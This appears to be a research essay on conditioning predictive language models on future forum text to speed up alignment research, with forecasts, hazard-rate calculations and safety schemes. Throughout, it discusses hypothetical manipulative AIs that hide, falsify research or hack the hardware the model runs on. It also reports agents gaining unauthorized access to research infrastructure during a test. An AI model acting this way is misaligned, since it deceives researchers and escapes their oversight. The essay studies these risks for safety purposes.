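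If the tenfold figure is right, AI already does about nine-tenths of the effective research labor at Anthropic, and the first clock may be close to running out there. A text detector might still classify nearly all public forum posts by experienced alignment researchers as human-written.

Alignment research might be further behind. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and many questions in alignment lack clear answers. METR's figure is for progress in capabilities, and no comparable public measurement exists for alignment.

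### When will AIs do most of the research?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give the top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

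Their methods gave a wide range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a slower pace in May 2026.

These forecasts changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report in November. They say this report was the biggest single reason for the change, so their forecast does not independently confirm METR's estimate. Anyone who had chosen a horizon from the August forecast would have had to choose again three months later.

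Other people expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

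Some forecasts have already proved too slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write. At that pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and after METR's report they calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

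### From a forecast to a hazard rate

A forecast has to become a hazard rate before it can go into the calculations. If an event has probability P of happening within t years and the hazard rate h is constant, then

h = −ln(1 − P) / t

The forecast for top-expert-dominating AI appeared on November 10, 2026, 1.14 years before the end of 2027. Its 35% to 65% chance over that period corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.38 to 0.92 a year.

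The slower forecasts imply a rate of about 0.2 per year. If Patel's expectation means an even chance by the start of 2030, the rate is 0.22. In August, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog reported that Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 at 23%, which implies a rate of 0.19. Kokotajlo's forecasts were the most aggressive in the group.

A constant rate probably gets the timing wrong, because in most of these forecasts a superhuman AI researcher comes first and then helps build the more capable AI. The danger is therefore below the average rate for the next few months and above it in late 2027.

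All these rates are for the arrival of a very capable AI, which might be harmless. Putting 0.4 or 0.9 directly into the rule for the best horizon would mean assuming that every such AI is manipulative.

### What is known about misaligned AIs?

No measurement gives the probability that a future AI will be manipulative, but AI agents have reportedly done things that nobody wanted. OpenAI reported that agents gained unauthorized access to its research infrastructure on July 19, 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. METR has also investigated agents' behavior in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

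Breaking into a computer system is very different from falsifying alignment research, let alone falsifying it for people who would read a prediction. Incident reports also don't give a rate, because the total number of tasks the agents carried out isn't public. Companies can report only the cases they notice, and a capable manipulator would try to avoid notice.

Official assessments describe risk in words rather than the numbers a calculation needs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A very low risk could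 be 1% or 0.01%, and the difference matters a lot to someone conditioning on an improbable outcome.

These judgments help most with the baseline probability, since they concern AIs that exist now. They suggest that this probability is low, at least for one company's models. A predictor trained on public text would have less evidence than METR did. It would have evidence that companies keep stronger models than they release, but not the redacted data about those models, so its baseline might well be higher than an insider's.

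Opinions about the next AIs differ widely. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose work on forecasting camera footage Hubinger and colleagues drew on, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Turning any of these judgments into a probability of manipulation would take a good deal of guesswork.

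### What horizons follow?

Let q be the chance that the first top-expert-dominating AI is manipulative. Ignoring the baseline, the chance that a text from t years ahead comes from a world with such a manipulative AI is q × (1 − e^(−ht)). The next table gives the longest horizon that keeps this chance at or below 2%, an illustrative limit.

| Chance that the AI is manipulative (q) | Hazard rate 0.2 | Hazard rate 0.4 | Hazard rate 0.9 |
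|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 5% | 2.6 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 months | 11 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 11 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

The horizon varies by a factor of 4.5 across the forecasts, but it depends much more on q, which is unknown. If q is 5%, the limit is seven months even on the fastest forecast, whereas if q is 50%, it is 11 weeks even on the slowest. Better evidence about whether the resulting AIs will be manipulative would therefore help more than better forecasts of AI progress.

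The table could be wrong in either direction. An AI might be able to mislead experts without being better than them at everything, which would shorten the safe horizon. Some misaligned AIs might have no interest in readers of predictions, which would lower q and lengthen the horizon.

The rule for the best horizon gives much later dates. With a q of 10%, a hazard rate of 0.4 and a loss worth five years of research, it gives 20 years. This is unreliable here because the rule assumes the danger never levels off, but under this forecast top-expert-dominating AI would almost certainly arrive long before then.

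The calculation changes if the predictor bases its forecast on our world, as a good one would. Suppose that alignment needs two more years of serial research, that each year read in advance saves a real year, and that the same dangerous AI arrives at the same time in both worlds. Someone who reads one year ahead then has one year of work left. If the AI arrives within that year, the prediction fails, but the researchers would have run out of time anyway. The best horizon is therefore one year, or half the remaining work, for any hazard rate and any q.

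The size of the benefit still depends on both. With a hazard rate of 0.4 and a q of 50%, reading one year ahead lowers the chance of disaster from about 28% to 16%. With a q of 10%, the chance falls from 5.5% to 3.3%. If the arrival dates in the two worlds were independent, reading ahead would bring no benefit in this example, because the risk in the prediction would cancel the time saved. Calculating the benefit also requires an estimate of how much research is left, and nobody has a good one.

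### Jermyn's five years, checked against what happened

In July 2022, Jermyn proposed asking a predictive model for the Alignment Forum as it would be five years later, in July 2027. More than four of those years have passed, so we can now check most of what an accurate predictor would have returned.

The writing would have been largely what Jermyn wanted. If Ruby's figures for LessWrong are a fair guide, people wrote nearly all the posts by established users in 2024 and most in 2026. The research behind the posts would have changed more, since some of the people who write them work at companies where AI now does much of the work. No known evidence suggests that a manipulative AI has shaped the forum's research, although a skilled one would leave little.

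This only weakly supports Jermyn's judgment that the risk was small. Even if there had been a 20% chance of a manipulative AI by the end of 2026, the forum would most likely have been without one.

The riskiest part of the five years is also still to come. At hazard rates of 0.4 to 0.9, top-expert-dominating AI has roughly a 20–45% chance of arriving by July 2027, or probably less if a superhuman AI researcher has to come first. A four-year request in 2022 would have avoided almost all of this danger but missed the most recent research.

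The same five-year request made today would end in December 2031. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the predicted world would have a 63% chance of containing a top-expert-dominating AI by then. The chance rises to 86% at a rate of 0.4 and 99% at 0.9. In 2022, Lucassen suggested in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that even ten years might be fine. A ten-year request made then would end in 2032 and, on any of these forecasts, would probably return text from a world with such an AI.

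## Can the predictor's own estimate of the danger be measured?

The forecasts of 2026 are people's estimates, but the text a user gets depends on the predictor's estimates. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that a manipulative AI will exist by a certain date, and the predictor assigns a 30% chance. About 30 of every 100 texts for that date will come from worlds with such an AI, even if the user has good reasons for the 2% estimate. The text depends in the same way on the predictor's estimate of how likely people are to reach a requested achievement.

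Modest errors in both estimates can make the user greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose the user puts the baseline chance of a manipulative AI at 1% and people's chance of reaching a result at 10%, but the predictor puts both at 3%. The chance that the text comes from a world with such an AI is then 51%, while the user expected 9%.

### Asking before conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues think users can avoid this danger for future events by checking the probability the model assigns to an event before conditioning on it. For example, a user could write a page dated 2030 that stops just before a yes or a no, and read the model's probabilities for the two words without generating any text. If the event were less probable than the baseline, the user would drop the request.

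They expect this to be much harder for an altered present. One likely reason is that the model already has evidence about what happened. A model that has seen last year's news will assign almost zero probability to a nuclear war having happened last year. We can learn little from that figure about how likely the war seemed beforehand, or what the model would infer if a prompt reported one.

### Reading the model's guess from labels

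Hubinger and colleagues' idea of marking training texts with dates and web addresses could also show which date and source the model assigns to a prompt. In a version they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, developers insert the labels at random points in the texts. Each label has an opening marker, followed by the address and date in random order. Since a label can appear anywhere, the model learns to predict its contents from the preceding text. A user can then type the opening marker at any point and read the model's probabilities for each date and address. This would show, for instance, whether the model treats a page headed "January 2030" as a real page from 2030 or as a joke from 2026.

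Developers could add an author field for texts they know an AI wrote. The user could then measure the predicted probability of an AI author after the forum's heading, and again after adding an achievement. If the probability rises from 5% to 40%, the achievement has multiplied the odds by about 13.

This measurement works only if the labels are honest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine labels in training. Users could still put false dates in prompts, since the model should learn only how labels work in its training data. But even an honest label records only what the data collectors believed. A manipulative AI that passes as a human researcher would get a human label, so the measurement would miss the AI authors that matter most.

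### The early evidence from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues did a crude version of this before-and-after reading with GPT-3.5, which answered "Sophia" before the article and "an AI writer" after it. They inferred from the second answer that the model by then gave most of its probability to an AI author.

This test is now mainly of historical interest, and the model's further training on human feedback is only one of its problems. The model was set to choose the most probable next word every time, so its output shows which word ranked first but not by how much. Even the first answer is ambiguous, because "Sophia" is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot. Repeating the test that day gave the same outputs, but a later attempt with the same settings gave different ones.

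Hubinger and colleagues also asked this version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years without any, and one about snow in New York in July. They concluded only tentatively that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

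### Do current models expect more AI authors at later dates?

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, came closest to testing this. They asked models whether a document's ideas came from a person or an AI, and which of the two wrote its prose. They then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either question, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, switched 29 of its verdicts about the ideas to AI and one to human.

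The stronger models might still expect far more AI authors in some years than in others. They had the whole document, and its wording can outweigh the date. If a person is 1,000 times more likely than an AI to produce that wording, the chance of an AI author is about 0.005% when AIs write a twentieth of that year's texts and 0.1% when they write half, so the verdict is "human" either way. The wording does seem to be that strong a clue for the best models, since Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose of only one in 9,687 human documents to an AI.

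A request for a post from 2030 supplies a date and a heading but no text. DeepSeek's result may therefore be more relevant here, because DeepSeek is worse at judging the text itself, so the date can matter more. Dates also affected some of the stronger models' reasoning. For texts that were entirely human, 9.5% of Opus 5.5's explanations cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When it used this argument on human ideas that an AI had put into words, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

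Models also have trouble recognizing text from AIs that are new to them. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exact model that wrote 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually attributed the 2026 texts to an older model from the same company. A predictor asked about 2030 has to guess how AIs that don't exist yet will write.

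A direct test would show a model only the forum's heading and a date, vary the year, and measure the probability it assigns to an AI author. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or run an experiment on whether better work raises that probability. That experiment would show models expert and amateur versions of the same task and ask who produced each.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested the reverse, whether the author's name changes how good a text seems. People and AI models chose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and passages by GPT-4 in the same 30 styles. Both groups chose GPT-4's passages more often when a false label credited them to Queneau, and the effect was about two and a half times as large for the AI judges. This suggests that models associate good prose with people, whereas in chess the strongest play is now a sign of a computer. Models may well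 make different associations for mathematics or alignment research.

### When a model's answer differs from its internal state

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could separate the two kinds of text well using the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers did not, and often leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts. The further training made the answers worse on average, which is another reason to be careful with GPT-3.5's answer.

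Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AIs. If that share rises from 10% to 50%, the odds of an AI author should grow ninefold. The base models changed their odds too little, and most of the assistants changed theirs too much. A user who asks a model for its estimate could therefore get a number that is wrong by an unknown amount, and the direction of the error may depend on how developers trained the model.

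Training a model to give better answers may not solve this. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training, its answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but tended to be wrong for short chat messages. Forum posts from 2030 could differ from the training examples in ways nobody can check today. Classifiers that use the model's internal activity look more promising, but they also need examples with known authors, which don't yet exist for 2030.

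A model's stated confidence can be misleading too. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the people who wrote recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged only 17%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average stated confidence of the five models tested but did very poorly.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

If a predictor forecasts well, its estimate of the danger is also a useful forecast for our own world. AI systems now do about as well as the best people on short-range questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in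 the individual ranking.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation.

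These results are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range, while the longer-range ones are still open. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the 50-day rule supports its point.

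The best forecasting systems also go beyond predicting text by searching for news, combining several models and adjusting the resulting probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus and about 80 outside sources, cites a test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Without search, a predictor's estimates might therefore be much less accurate than those of the system built around it.

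Tournaments are also a poor test of very small probabilities, which matter most for the baseline. If each event has a 1% chance of happening, a tournament needs about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. And 38% of the winners in a fall 2025 bot tournament kept their forecasts from getting too close to 0% or 100%. This protects a bot's score from rare blunders, but it also hides whether the bot would have answered 1% or 0.01%.

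### How accuracy falls with distance

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that AI forecasts generally became more accurate as an event came closer. Some models beat prediction markets when the event was relatively far off, but the markets were more accurate close to the event because they took in news faster.

For a predictor without search, the relevant distance is the time since its training data ended. The Metaculus review cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark on which models' accuracy fell over four years by 21.5% for true-or-false questions and 11.3% for multiple-choice ones. If the first figure is a relative fall, a model that started at 65% would end at 51%, barely better than chance. Letting the models look up newer information reduced the decline but didn't remove it, and a model making predictions about 2030 can't look up documents from that year.

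Asking a current model to forecast from the viewpoint of an earlier year is a poor way to test longer horizons, because models can't reliably ignore what happened next. In one study in the review, there was a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to pretend that they didn't know the outcomes.

Models whose training data really ended long ago would give a fairer test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several models trained only on historical texts, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models predicted events less well from around the date their training data ended. The test was meant to check whether later information had leaked into the data, not to measure forecasting skill. But researchers could use the same models to measure how quickly forecasts get worse over ten or twenty years, including forecasts of who will be writing and with what technology.

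### An AI that hides

A manipulative AI would have good reason to hide. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that the predictor learns about the world only from the internet, and that such an AI can keep signs of its presence off the internet. Lucassen points out that hiding doesn't change the average probability the predictor gives to such an AI being present, but makes the predictor less certain in any particular case.

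Because a manipulative AI could hide, the predictor's baseline estimate that one exists stays higher than it otherwise would, even if none exists. If there is a manipulative AI in 2% of the worlds that could have produced the training data, and these AIs always hide, then the lack of traces is no evidence and the predictor's estimate stays at 2%.

Hiding also makes repeated requests more dangerous. If the predictor can't distinguish worlds with a manipulative AI from worlds without one, each text has a separate 2% chance of coming from a world with one, and someone who reads 50 texts has about a 64% chance of reading at least one such text. If the predictor could distinguish them, all the texts would come from the same kind of world, and a reader who didn't know which kind would face a 2% risk in total, however many texts they read.

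A predictor forecasts observations, which limits what a user can measure, because news reports wouldn't reveal a well-hidden AI. The user could ask how likely the news of 2030 is to report a manipulative AI and get an answer near zero, even if 2% of the predicted worlds contain one. Lucassen lists as an open question whether anyone can safely test a model's probabilities for natural and manipulated worlds. A predictor that can answer questions about facts, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, would suit this task better.

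### What the training text says about AI

The predictor's prior probability of a manipulative AI comes from its training data. Lucassen suggests trying to lower it by leaving out texts that make such an AI seem likely, but warns that the predictor would become less capable and might no longer produce useful research.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on text about AI can change how it behaves. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behavior. When the added documents were about well-behaved AI, misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Training the models further as assistants weakened these effects without removing them.

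The experiment measured how a model behaves when it acts as an AI, rather than how many future AIs it predicts will be manipulative. The two may be connected, because a model that only predicts text would play an AI by predicting what an AI would do. If the same documents also cut the predictor's probability that a powerful AI author is manipulative to a fifth, the risk from such authors would fall by the same factor. Nobody seems to have tested whether the documents change a model's forecasts in this way.

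A predictor that is too optimistic about AI would be safer to read, because the risk depends on the worlds it predicts from. But the research it predicts might be worse. If AIs in the predicted world reliably behave well, researchers there have less reason to work on alignment or to look for flaws in each other's proposals. Removing the pessimistic texts harms the research more directly, because many of those texts are on the Alignment Forum, and a predictor needs the forum's past posts to predict its future ones.

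## How can one get more research without a later date?

A user who has chosen a short horizon can still try to get more research out of it. The simplest way is to make many short requests instead of one long one.

### Many short runs

Hubinger and colleagues would give each part of the alignment problem to a separate run of the model. If one run predicts a year of work by the whole field, twelve runs on twelve subproblems give twelve years' worth of work, though no series of results that build on one another spans more than a year. The user has to put the parts together, but can use another run to find promising ways to split up the research.

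But if the field needs ten more years and half of that work is serial, five years remain however many runs the user makes.

Each run also adds risk. If each run independently has a 1% chance of coming from a world with a manipulative AI, 100 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one such world. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p runs, where p is the risk per run, because the user should expect to encounter one manipulative AI in that many runs.

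If the hazard rate is constant, independent short runs are no safer per year of research than one long run. At 1% a year, five one-year runs carry the same 4.9% risk as one five-year run. Short runs are safer only if the hazard rate is rising. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and climbs steadily, reaching 2% after one year and 3% after two. Five one-year runs then carry a risk of about 7%, compared with 16% for one five-year run. A baseline probability narrows the gap, because each run is another chance to land in a world where the AI already exists. With a baseline of 1%, the risk is 12% for the five short runs and 17% for the long one.

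Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made a related correction in a forum note about ways to strengthen a model that imitates people. She first ranked parallel copies as the safest method, but withdrew the ranking because the model would sample the outside world anew for each copy.

### When the runs stand or fall together

The 63% figure assumes that the predictor itself is uncertain whether a manipulative AI will exist. If the predictor is certain either way and only we are uncertain, 100 runs carry the same 1% risk as one.

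Each run draws separately from the predictor's distribution, so the predictor's own uncertainty gives each run an independent risk. But our uncertainty about that distribution makes the runs' risks correlated, because they all draw from the same one.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that the predictor's estimate is 10% and a 10 in 11 chance that it is 0.1%. The risk of a single run is still 1%, but the risk of 100 runs is about 18%.

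Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping the requests similar, so that the answer is more likely to be the same for all of them. Kosoy suggests giving the model more information about the outside world to reduce its own uncertainty. Neither measure is guaranteed to work. If a user manages to read the predictor's estimate and it really is 1%, then the runs are independent and doing 100 of them is a bad idea.

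Comparing runs is less useful when they are correlated. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking several runs the same question and taking the majority answer. With 11 independent runs and a 10% risk of manipulation in each, manipulated answers would form a majority only about 0.03% of the time, compared with 10% if the runs were perfectly correlated. Voting also suits short answers better than research posts, and it requires that a single manipulated output do no harm by itself. Even with independent runs, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 11 is manipulated, and Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predicted AI might try to hack the computers the model runs on.

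### Steering the researchers, then asking what they regret

Jermyn proposed conditioning on researchers spending more of their time on the most important parts of alignment, so that each year produces more useful research. Suppose one problem gets 10% of the field's effort. Five years of posts would then contain the equivalent of half a year of the whole field's work on that problem. If the user conditions on a 30% share, the same five years would contain a year and a half of work, which would take 15 years at the original share.

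Jermyn expected mild changes of this kind to add little risk. If the field had a one-in-four chance of turning to the problem anyway, the condition multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by four, so a 1% risk becomes about 4%. That added risk may well be worth taking for a threefold increase, but only if the user has picked the right problem. Users could also condition on other events, such as a chip shortage that lengthens the safe period by slowing AI.

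Jermyn's other proposal, which helps with picking the problem, is to let five predicted years pass and then ask what people in the field wish they had done instead. Readers might disagree with the answer, but they would learn where several research agendas run into trouble without working on each for years. Jermyn wanted to run plain, directed and retrospective requests side by side and use the results to decide what to ask next.

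In this scheme, a person reads each answer and writes a new request that starts from the real present. Jermyn distinguished this from recursion, in which the predicted researchers would consult predictions of their own. But the separation can break down. If a retrospective praises a technique that nobody has invented yet, and the user then asks for more work on that technique by name, the new request contains an idea that has appeared too early. A request for work on the general topic would reveal less.

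A retrospective is also easy to fake. A manipulative AI could waste the reader's time by recommending a reasonable-sounding agenda that leads nowhere, which is easier than writing a proof with a hidden flaw.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the variation of asking the model how people should condition it. They think human researchers are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment outright, so the predictor is less likely to attribute a good answer to an AI. But the predicted researchers might not know a safe way to do it either, and a careful company that had invested heavily in predictors would then have wasted its lead over less careful ones. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question beforehand, which would also make a predictor more likely to forecast success.

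### Feeding each output into the next run

None of these methods produces a longer chain of results than one run contains. Jermyn rejected the obvious way to extend the chain, which is to present the first run's research to the predictor as if it existed today and ask for what comes next. The reason was that research appearing so suddenly is evidence of a powerful AI.

Suppose the baseline probability of a manipulative AI is 1%, and that a year's worth of new research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing overnight in a natural world. A manipulative AI could publish that research at any time, so adding it to the prompt makes the natural explanation a thousand times less likely relative to the AI one. The chance of a natural world is about 9% after the first year's research, and falls to about 0.01% after a second year's worth if that is equally unlikely.

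The chance of a natural world stops falling once the predictor accounts for the possibility that a model like itself may have written the research. If it assigns a 0.5% chance to a natural world in which people published an honest predictor's output, the chance of a natural world never falls below about a third.

A user who chains runs must either give the earlier research false dates or ask for text from a later year. With honest dates, the first run's posts would be dated 2027 to 2031, and the next request would ask for 2036. This would avoid the suspicion, since nothing would appear too early, but the user would take on all the risk of asking for text from ten years ahead.

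Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this problem rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which a model answers a large question by answering smaller ones in separate runs and passing the answers between them. They also worry that training the model on the combined results teaches it that AIs write the kind of text the user wants. If the model isn't a pure predictor, it might also choose its early outputs to make the later ones easier to predict.

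In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen is more willing to string runs together if long uninterrupted stretches of research turn out to be valuable and very unlikely to occur otherwise. He says only that the user would "somehow" insert the conclusions of one run into the next, the step the others consider dangerous.

### Restarting the same period with notes

In a reply under Wentworth's 2022 post, Kosoy proposed a way to get serial research without moving the date later, citing an earlier note in which she had called it "amplifying by subjective time". The model predicts what a researcher will write after working for a short period. The researcher starts with notes from a previous run of the same period, builds on them, and leaves longer notes for the next run. Kosoy compared this to *Groundhog Day*, a film about a man who relives the same day over and over, except that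 her researcher doesn't remember earlier runs.

The risk then grows with the amount of research multiplied by today's hazard rate, rather than by the average rate over all the years covered, as in a single long run. With the rising hazard rate used above, one ten-year run has a 45% risk, while ten restarts of the first year have a total risk of 14%. With a baseline of 1%, these figures become 46% and 22%. Kosoy acknowledged that the hazard rate might already be considerable by the time anyone can build such a model.

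Her note gives the example of 1,000 rounds with a 0.1% risk in each. If the rounds are independent, the total risk is about 63%, not the 37% she gives, which is the chance that every round is safe. If the model could predict with certainty whether an AI would succeed in that period, the total risk would be only 0.1%.

The restarts yield less than an unbroken stretch of the same length. If reading the notes takes two months of every year, ten restarts provide a little over eight years of research. Researchers also lose the hunches they can't easily write down at each restart. An experiment that takes longer than the period can't finish, so the method suits mathematics better than work that requires training large models.

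Whether restarting avoids the objection to chained runs depends on how the model receives the notes. If the user puts them in a text predictor's prompt, as a document that already exists on the first day, they are research that appeared overnight and the objection fully applies. Kosoy had in mind a model that imitates a particular researcher in a fixed procedure, who expects to receive notes. She added that the model could occasionally query the real researcher to check that its predictions are still accurate. If the real researcher regularly received such notes, the model would have examples of advanced notes arriving in a world without a manipulative AI, so their arrival would be only weak evidence of one.

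This answers the objection only if the model learns to treat the notes as part of the procedure. Notes far better than anything in the examples could still look like the work of a hidden AI. A single manipulated run would also pass its notes to every later run, even if the model treated them as ordinary.

Kosoy thought the early rounds would contribute more of the risk, since later researchers could defend themselves using what earlier ones had found. But defenses take time to build even when people know how, so she wanted the researcher to be able to move the starting date forward and benefit from better defenses in the outside world. She also expected the method to be more dangerous if AI advances quickly, because defenders with only what existed at the start of the period would face an attacking AI with the power available at the end.

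### Training only on older text

All these methods leave the baseline probability of a manipulative AI unchanged, and most of them sample from the predictor many times. A predictor trained only on older text, and asked about nothing later than the present, would have a lower baseline. Suppose the cutoff reduces the total probability the predictor assigns to a manipulative AI from 1% to 0.1%. If we condition on an outcome that has a 1% chance of happening naturally, the chance that it happened naturally rises from about 50% to 91%.

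If a user asks a model with data up to 2020 to predict the Alignment Forum of 2026 and specifies only the date, the model imitates posts that anybody can already read. To learn something new, the user has to ask how the years since 2020 might have gone differently.

Lucassen suggests using hindsight. Researchers might now see that an agenda they neglected in 2020 would have worked, and that they neglected it mostly by chance. They could condition the older model on their having pursued that agenda and read the results. The condition is fairly probable under the model, and they have six years of experience to help them choose it. Lucassen had no actual example, since nobody had that hindsight yet.

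Predicting the past also reduces the danger of self-fulfilling predictions, because the output cannot change the events it describes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this protection is incomplete. The model might infer from its own size, design or amount of training data that somebody built it, and then predict only histories that lead to its creation. For example, a model trained on text up to 2015 with the computing power of 2026 might infer that powerful AI would soon exist, or even predict that it arrived earlier than it did.

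A predictor with a past cutoff has less information. If its data stops in 2020, it lacks the alignment research of the following six years and would have to work out much of it before it could add anything new. Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing this loss of data by building datasets now that are large and rich enough to train good models well into the future.

### What history-only models can do

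Several groups have trained models on text from before a fixed date, though for other purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes a number of them. ChronoGPT (2025) is a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to make financial forecasts that don't rely on later information. Ranke-4B (2025) has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. TypewriterLM (2026) was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

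The largest model in this group is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it only on text from before 1931. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, this text contained 260 billion tokens, and the developers taught the chat version to answer questions using examples from reference works of the same era. They also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers and trained it on synthetic chats with Claude, so the chat version isn't free of modern influence.

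Particle.news' *Talkie, a 13B ‘Vintage’ AI Trained on Pre-1931 Texts* reports that Talkie did worse on benchmarks than a model of the same size trained on modern web text, but did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. One of the main problems was errors in the scanned text. A 2020 cutoff would avoid that problem because most of the text would be digital.

Other comparisons mix the effects of old data and model size. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, which ought to favor Talkie. Talkie's base version did best when the test measured which answers a model gave the highest probability. But when models had to answer knowledge questions, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much more capable modern model, scored 98.2. Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model, scored only 25.5, so Talkie's old data probably explains little of the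 gap between Talkie and Gemini.

These models also show what happens when a predictor has to go beyond its cutoff. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their finding that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. A model from 2020 that predicts 2026 has to cover a much shorter period, but six years of recent AI research may contain as many surprises as several decades of general news.

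*A Language Model from 1913* compares how many bits various models need to encode each byte of text from before and after their cutoffs. More bits mean worse predictions. TypewriterLM's base version needed 30% more for the later text and Talkie's 41% more. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, needed 42% more, so the increase isn't unique to models trained on old books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with a cutoff, says researchers should compare such increases with those of a control model. Without one, they can't tell whether the predictor lacks information or the later text is harder to predict.

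A cutoff is also hard to enforce. *Lüshi-1840* reports a trace of later writing, from modern editors' notes that cite Yu Yue, a scholar who became known after 1840. Web pages have the same problem because people keep editing them. TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, therefore uses reconstructed old versions of Wikipedia articles. A few leaked facts would do little harm to a financial forecast, but a leaked article about the AI systems of 2026 could raise the baseline that the cutoff was supposed to lower.

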